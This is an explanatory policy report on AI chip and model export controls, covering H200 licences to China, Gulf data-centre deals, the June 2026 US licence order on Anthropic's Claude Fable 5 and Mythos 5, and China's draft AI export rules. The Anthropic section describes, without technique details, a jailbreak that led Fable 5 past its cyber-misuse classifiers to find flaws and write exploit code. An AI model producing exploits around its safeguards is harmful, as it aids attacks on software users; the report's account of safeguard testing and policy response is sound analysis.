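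Chips for use in American data centres are exempt, as are those for repairs, research, start-ups, the public sector, and consumer or civilian industrial products outside data centres. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes the duty as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, says the data-centre exemption let $143.2 billion of processing units enter the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. The tariff's narrow technical ranges also contributed, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too fast to fall within either one.

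The exemption may not last. A government review that could have removed it was due on 1 July, but officials had not published the review by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick plans a broad chip tariff that would spare companies committed to manufacturing in the United States. The present tariff taxes almost nothing except sales to China, but a broad one would raise the cost of American data centres.

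### Approvals and deliveries

BIS does not normally publish licences, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release the records for these chips. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million, and BIS had approved about a quarter of that number, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered 879,868 chips across 21 applications by 11 May, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

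EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the approvals by buyer. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to the search company Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD could sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, to the ride-hailing company DiDi and to the video company Kuaishou. Under the 50 percent cap, AMD could fill those four orders only if American users had received at least 600,000 of the same chip.

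Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are also on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The list mainly restricts Pentagon purchasing and does not by itself prohibit exports, so these approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, but they raise doubts about how closely officials looked at the buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. In response to the committee's release, a BIS spokesperson cited the rule's additional security requirements and the department's record of reporting both approvals and rejections to Congress.

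Few of the approved chips reached mainland China. The records in the committee's release are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. By then the main obstacle was China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which had to approve each purchase. In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, the Financial Times reported. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which summarises that report, adds that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland. Regulators steered buyers towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run that many chips.

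Chinese officials also told Alibaba, ByteDance, the AI developer DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, and that they should give priority to Chinese chips for running them. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The Information first published these details in July, and they appear in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November. The story also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

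Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, so most of the Hong Kong stockpile cannot have been part of those sales. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping such chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

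US policy had not changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, since a new rule that week had limited China's remote access to newer chips. At the start of December 2026, a Chinese company could still get a US licence for H200s, but Nvidia was not delivering them and Beijing had not approved large imports.

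### The American AI Exports Program

For other countries, the administration wants to sell much more than chips. Trump created the American AI Exports Program by Executive Order 14320, signed on 23 July 2025, to spread what the order calls the American AI technology stack. The stack is everything a customer needs to use AI, from the processor to the finished application. A package has to contain five parts:

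- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services,
- systems for preparing and labelling data,
- AI models,
- measures to secure the models and systems, and
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming.

No single company sells all of these at the highest level, so the order invites proposals from industry-led consortia. A proposal for Kenya's hospitals, for example, might combine Nvidia servers, an American cloud company's data centre, a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and a program that helps doctors read scans. The consortium would have to name the target country or region, say who would build, own and operate the data centre, and list the federal support it wanted.

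The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. The winners become "priority AI export packages" and get preferred access to existing government finance, including loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank, equity investment and political risk insurance from the Development Finance Corporation, and feasibility studies from the Trade and Development Agency. This help matters most in poorer countries, where a buyer may want an American system but cannot borrow cheaply enough to pay for it.

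A selected package still needs any required export licences. The order requires every package to comply with export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies, so BIS could refuse to license the chips in a package that another part of the Commerce Department had promoted.

The US government has also sought political agreements to support such exports. In October 2025 Japan and South Korea each signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States that includes cooperation on exporting the full AI stack. These memoranda between governments do not commit any customer to buy anything. The largest infrastructure deals came from the Gulf and began two months before the program existed.

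### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, and American companies are to operate much of the computing power. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and to strengthen its rules against diversion. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed company, Humain, which announced large chip purchases that same week.

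Licences came more slowly than announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. On 10 July 2026 the administration loosened controls on exports of AI chips, military equipment and spacecraft to the Emirates. Kessler defended this decision before Congress four days later and said he did not think the Diffusion Rule was worth replacing.

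| | H200 sales to China | Gulf agreements | American AI Exports Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Older chips | Newest chips and data centres | Chips, cloud, models and applications |
| Usual operator | The Chinese buyer | American companies and local partners | Whoever the consortium proposes |
| Main terms | Volume cap, US testing, customer checks | Security, reporting, investment in the US | Compliance with export controls |
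| Financial side | 25 percent tariff paid to the US | Gulf money for US data centres | US loans, guarantees and insurance |

The Gulf deals give Washington more influence after delivery than the Chinese licences do, because American companies running data centres in Abu Dhabi can cut off customers there. Once an H200 is in Tencent's own data centre, Washington can only refuse to license its replacement.

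### The dispute over selling to China

Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Engineers write much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and must rework and test it before it runs well on another company's chips. A developer that keeps buying Nvidia hardware has less reason to do that work, and Chinese chipmakers lose revenue and feedback from demanding customers. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued in April that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

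Beijing appears to take this argument seriously. Its officials held back chips that Chinese companies wanted, reportedly because they were concerned about dependence on American technology. But the argument's main weakness is that a government able to ration imports can let in enough H200s for the most difficult work and reserve the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. Under the reported instructions, DeepSeek and others would train their models on American hardware, while Chinese chipmakers would keep the business of running models, which grows with every new user.

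Opponents object that the sales relieve China's most serious shortage. The H200 has abilities that Chinese alternatives do not yet match, especially for training. If BIS's approvals had all turned into deliveries, they would have supplied:

879,868 × 15,800 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP.

This treats every chip as an H200, so it is slightly low. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, planned to produce about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, Bloomberg reported in September 2025. At roughly 12,500 TPP each, they would total 7.5 billion TPP. The American licences therefore covered almost twice the computing power of a year's planned production of Huawei's main AI chip. They also covered more than 17 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a country such as India over three years.

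How much a developer benefits depends on how many chips it has in one place. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H200s need almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training compute at which the former US control on model weights began to apply. The 75,000 that BIS approved for Alibaba would need about 39 days. The small deliveries of 2026 were therefore useful for experiments and smaller models, but they did not give any one company a cluster as large as those of the leading American companies.

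Prices offer some evidence that the shortage is real. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Such large orders for weaker chips suggest that the companies cannot get enough good domestic ones. However, the prices reflect Beijing's import limits as well as American controls, and there is no clear way to separate their effects.

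It is harder to show that the shortage slows the development of Chinese models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for China, which the United States had allowed until October 2023. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of 10^26. It nevertheless performed close to the best American models of the time. Critics of the controls see this as proof that good engineering can make up for missing chips. Supporters point out that DeepSeek used American chips, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

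The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This gap is consistent with both positions. Chip controls may have kept it from closing, but American developers also had a head start and more money, and Chinese developers could narrow the gap by learning from published research and from the outputs of American models. Comparing the best models also doesn't measure how many people each country can serve with them. A chip shortage may affect that number before it affects the quality of the models, because a company trains a model once but needs computing power every time someone uses it.

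## The June 2026 US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In July 2025 the Trump administration set out to sell American AI abroad. On 12 June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later.

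*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. No court ruled on whether the government had the power to do so. The answer depends mainly on whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export.

### Launch and shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its later account of the case,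 that it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, or ways to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. People close to the matter said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report.

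Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon shared the findings with Anthropic first. On Friday 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials, though people familiar with the conversation said his concerns were about frontier models in general.

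Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. Anthropic had to obtain an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg story. The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

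### The dispute over the bypass

Administration officials described the letter as a last resort. One told Axios' *Scoop* that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the government, which tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In a similar account summarised by Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass, that it made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response.

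Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to the company, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

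Two weeks later the company reported tests to support this, in which several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit reproduced it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If those results are right, withholding Fable 5 from foreigners did not deny China the ability shown in Amazon's report.

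However, the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers did. The government's case is stronger if officials were worried about what a more determined attacker might do next, because Mythos was the model behind Fable's safeguards. A small gap in those safeguards was some evidence of larger ones. The government has not published its own technical assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight officials gave to that possibility.

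The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials say they asked for changes before they acted. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Anthropic had not received detailed concerns before the order. Both accounts could be true if officials made an urgent request on 12 June without explaining it fully. Politico later reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

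Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the new order to that dispute, while the administration said the two were unrelated. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the bypass. Only anonymous sources support this account.

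### Partial release and lifting

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

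Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the model. Mythos had a short list of known users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable, so Fable's safety depended much more on its classifiers.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the shutdown, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

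Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

| Period | Who needed a licence | Fable 5 in practice | Mythos 5 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Nobody | Open to the public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | All foreign nationals | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 to 30 June | All foreign nationals for Fable; those outside Anthropic and the listed organisations for Mythos | Off for everyone | Returning to listed US organisations |
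| From 1 July | Nobody | Open to the public | Listed US organisations, with more to follow |

Lutnick attached three conditions to lifting the controls, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

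Anthropic published a longer set of commitments on the same day:

- **Early access.** It will give government testers expanded access before release to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test the safeguards as well as the model, with help from Anthropic's engineers.
- **Information.** It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication.
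- **Research.** It will assign teams and computing power to joint work on AI security.
- **Common standards.** It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first criterion. An agreed scale would have let the two sides discuss the bypass's severity more precisely in June.

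### The two legal powers

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert said the department had never used this power before, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

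The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), deals with foreign military intelligence. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or be put to a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The item need not be on the control list, but it must be "subject to the EAR", and the transaction must be an export, a re-export or a transfer within a country.

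Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared such users could deploy the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

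It is also unclear what kind of item a model is. The most likely category is "technology", which the Act defines as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify that item. The EAR's definition of technology contains the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and does not refer to AI systems of this kind. The Diffusion Rule's unenforced entry for model weights, 4E091, was still in the regulations, but the letter did not rely on it.

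### Weights, outputs or access

Rozenshtein writes that the order could have controlled the weights, the dangerous things the model can write, or any use of the model. These readings lead to very different results.

The weights fit export law best, because they are a file that someone can send abroad. But the weights of Claude models stay on servers that Anthropic controls when customers use them, so a licence requirement for weights would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have stopped foreign employees from working on the models, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. It also would not have fixed the bypass, because a jailbreak changes what a model writes without revealing its weights. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the EAR's exception for widely disseminated software, but that seems doubtful for the weights, since Anthropic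 had sold access to the model widely but had never distributed the model itself.

Dangerous outputs are closer to what worried officials. If a model writes working instructions for a cyberattack tool, and the tool is an item under the EAR, the instructions may be "information necessary" to develop or use it. A foreign customer who reads them has received them, so there is little doubt about the export. But this reading covers only certain answers, whereas the letter named the models as a whole and did not mention outputs. To justify blocking all use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's classifiers could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the legal question would depend on the factual dispute about how good the safeguards were.

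The third reading, that any access counts, matches what happened but is the hardest to support in law. Lawyers disagree on whether the letter went that far. Mayer Brown reads it as treating API access as a controlled release. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, finds this unclear because the letter referred to "sending or taking" the model out of the country, which could mean only the weights.

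The second letter is evidence for the broader reading. On 26 June Lutnick exempted the listed organisations' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic was restoring those organisations' access to the model, not giving them its weights. The exemption would have had little purpose unless Commerce thought that using the model required a licence.

### Why using a model had not counted as an export

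Companies had good reason to think that giving foreign users remote access to a model did not count as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated the use of software on a remote server as a service, not an export, as long as the customer did not receive technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. Like a user of online accounting software, a Fable user in Toronto typed a request and got an answer without seeing the code.

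The rules on deemed exports support the same conclusion, because they require a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is access that goes unused. The definition also leaves out object code, so a foreign employee may run a controlled program on an office computer. It would be odd for the law to treat typing questions into a program on someone else's computer more strictly.

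The government's best reply is probably that customers can copy some of what a model can do through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this. Harvard Law Review responds that the regulations exclude object code, even though skilled programmers can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of effort. Distillation also takes an enormous number of queries, so a control designed to prevent it would apply to bulk accounts, not to a Canadian lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract.

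The nearest precedent for the Anthropic letter is a warning BIS issued in 2025. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS warned that providing access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if this might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or other arms-embargoed countries. However, the warning covered only chips, a limited group of countries and particular uses.

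Other laws would not clearly have served the government better. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, already cover some cloud services. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The Remote Access Security Act

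Congress was already trying to close the same gap. The House of Representatives had passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, and on 12 January 2026 it passed a new one 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The text, in US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can control under the 2018 Act. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item physically located elsewhere, if the Secretary finds the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

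Members said the bill would fill a gap in existing law. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. The bill is evidence that legislators thought Commerce lacked this power, but it does not prove they were right, because a court would interpret the words Congress enacted in 2018, and one chamber's later opinion of them carries limited weight.

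The House text is much broader than the debate, which was nearly all about Chinese companies renting American chips. One cosponsor told members it covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the definition applies to any foreign person. IAPS thinks the text also appears to cover software offered over the internet, which would give BIS clear authority over access to American models. Such a law would largely remove the central objection to the Anthropic letter.

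The Senate's version, S. 3519, would not have that effect, because it is limited to rented computing infrastructure, to items on the control list and to users linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS recommends extending it to managed services that let customers train models. If Congress chooses to include access to models, IAPS advises it to set careful limits, so that officials rely less on powers unsuited to the purpose. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it there in August 2026.

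### A licence requirement for every foreign person

Even if using a model is an export, the letter's reach was new. Is-informed letters usually concern particular customers or uses, and section 744.22 applies to named countries. Lutnick used that section to require licences worldwide, as well as for any foreigner in the United States without permanent residence or a similar protected status. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent", and Just Security also describes the order's breadth as unprecedented.

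One practical argument for covering everyone is that a provider that can't verify nationality can't reliably exclude only the users of concern. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Oslo or connect through Tokyo. BIS had relied on a similar concern about diversion when it wrote the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirements, but that rule made exceptions for close partners and placed no new restriction on API access. The June letter restricted API access without such exceptions, and it cut off allied governments that were using the models to protect their own networks.

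The control was also too narrow for its purpose because it restricted access by nationality, although the risk came from what users might do. An American criminal would not have needed a licence to use Fable 5, and lost access only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners.

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal court in Washington, asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which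 the sanctions law protects.

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* could have produced the first ruling on whether access to a model is an export. But Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers. A short-lived order is hard to test in court because the customer's reason to sue can disappear before a judge rules.

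### The argument over control by private letter

The main advantage of a letter is speed. Lutnick's took effect three days after the launch, while drafting a rule with technical thresholds, country groups and exceptions would have taken much longer. A letter also lets officials act on a weakness without describing it to potential attackers, and it does not restrict other companies. It is easy to reverse, as Lutnick showed twice in June. The government can also point to results, since within three weeks Anthropic had improved a classifier and promised earlier testing.

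Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the process at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter. Kessler said is-informed letters do not require such a review.

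That answer is more convincing for section 744.22(b), which is a power to notify a company, than for section 4817, which concerns emerging technologies. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick whether officials had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believed section 4817 required. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

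Critics of private letters most dislike the lack of public criteria. A developer could not have learned from any public document in June which capability, or which weakness in its safeguards, would lead to a licence requirement. OpenAI's models remained on sale, although Anthropic said they could do the same things. Officials may have had a sound reason for the difference, but without a published standard nobody outside could tell a security judgment from favouritism. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all.

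Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the order's aim because it kept the models from allies just when they needed them for cyber defence.

Few of the critics thought the government should have no power at all. Anthropic itself said in June that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write standards and a procedure. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step: BIS could use its existing system to list models above a published technical threshold under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. This would not settle whether access is an export, but developers would at least know which models concerned the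 government.

A public standard would probably have prevented much of the confusion in June with little loss of security. Secrecy is most justified for the details of a particular weakness, and officials could keep those confidential while publishing the test they apply and the steps that lead to a decision. An emergency letter would still be useful for an unforeseen risk that the standard did not cover.

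### The voluntary process and GPT-5.6

In an executive order of 2 June, only ten days before the letter, President Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would then choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Axios reported that Sacks had worked to keep a licensing regime out of the order because he feared that the biggest laboratories would come to control their own regulator.

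On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, and released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not consider the process quite optimal. The request makes it less likely that officials were concerned only about Anthropic, though OpenAI could negotiate before its launch and never had to withdraw a model from customers.

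There is no report that OpenAI received a letter of its own, and the government may not have needed to send one. At the July hearing Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose maker ignores the executive order's process. A developer that declines the voluntary review therefore risks a licence requirement. The link between cooperation and controls is more direct for Anthropic, because cooperating on future models was a condition of getting the controls lifted.

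Kessler also told the committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. According to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), the White House did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

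In October the White House and some of the leading developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, another voluntary document, which outlines a path to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The promised process has been written down, but the public has not seen its main document. A voluntary commitment does not amend the Export Administration Regulations, so Commerce could still send another developer a letter like the one Anthropic received.

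## China's draft export controls on AI models and agents

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the largest models and advanced agents (AI systems that use other software to carry out long tasks). A company would need a licence to hand such a model to a foreign customer but could still sell API access. The US government took nearly the opposite position in its June order to Anthropic.

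The proposal appeared in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48. The ministries took comments on its draft list of technologies until 15 November and had not adopted the list by early December. The announcement also created a duty to register exports of the listed technologies, and that duty has applied since the day of publication.

### The export catalogue and the dual-use rules

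China has two sets of export rules that could apply to AI, and MOFCOM runs both.

One set of controls covers trade in technology and rests on the Foreign Trade Law and State Council regulations from 2001. Under these rules, a Chinese company exports technology when it sells a patent to a foreign buyer, licenses know-how or provides technical services abroad. The ministries list the controlled technologies in the export catalogue. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation of the July 2025 edition by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that prohibited technologies may not be exported under any circumstances, while restricted technologies, a much longer list, need a licence.

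The 2001 regulations divide licensing into two stages. A company first applies for a letter of intent, which it must have before negotiating the substance of a deal with the foreign party. It then submits the signed contract and applies for the licence. Officials can therefore stop a deal before the two sides have agreed on a price.

The catalogue gives almost identical grounds for prohibiting a technology and for restricting one, including national security, the public interest, public morality, health and the environment. The ministries therefore have wide freedom to choose whether to prohibit a technology or restrict it.

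The other set of rules covers dual-use items. CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* translates the main regulation, which replaced separate rules on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile goods. Under it, MOFCOM decides which items count as dual-use and which countries and end users may receive those items, much as BIS does in the United States. The catalogue has no country groups, so exporting a restricted technology requires a licence whatever country the buyer is in.

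By choosing the catalogue, the ministries treated frontier AI mainly as know-how that a company might sell, license or lose in a foreign takeover. They had treated battery technology the same way in July 2025, when they added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries to the catalogue. CSET took this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in those technologies.

### The 2020 entry and the sale of TikTok

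The catalogue had already shaped one large AI deal. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Much of TikTok's value lies in the recommendation algorithm that picks the next video for each user. Two weeks after the order, the ministries expanded the restricted part of the catalogue to include personalised recommendation technology based on data analysis, along with several speech and AI interface technologies.

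The new entry meant that ByteDance needed a licence to sell TikTok's algorithm, although it did not mention TikTok. A sale therefore required approval from both the Chinese and US governments. The 2020 sale never went through. When a deal closed in January 2026, a joint venture with mostly American owners took over the US app, while ByteDance kept a minority stake and licensed the algorithm to the venture. Licensing a restricted technology to a foreign company is also an export, so the deal still required the Chinese government's approval.

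### Forty technologies in three fields

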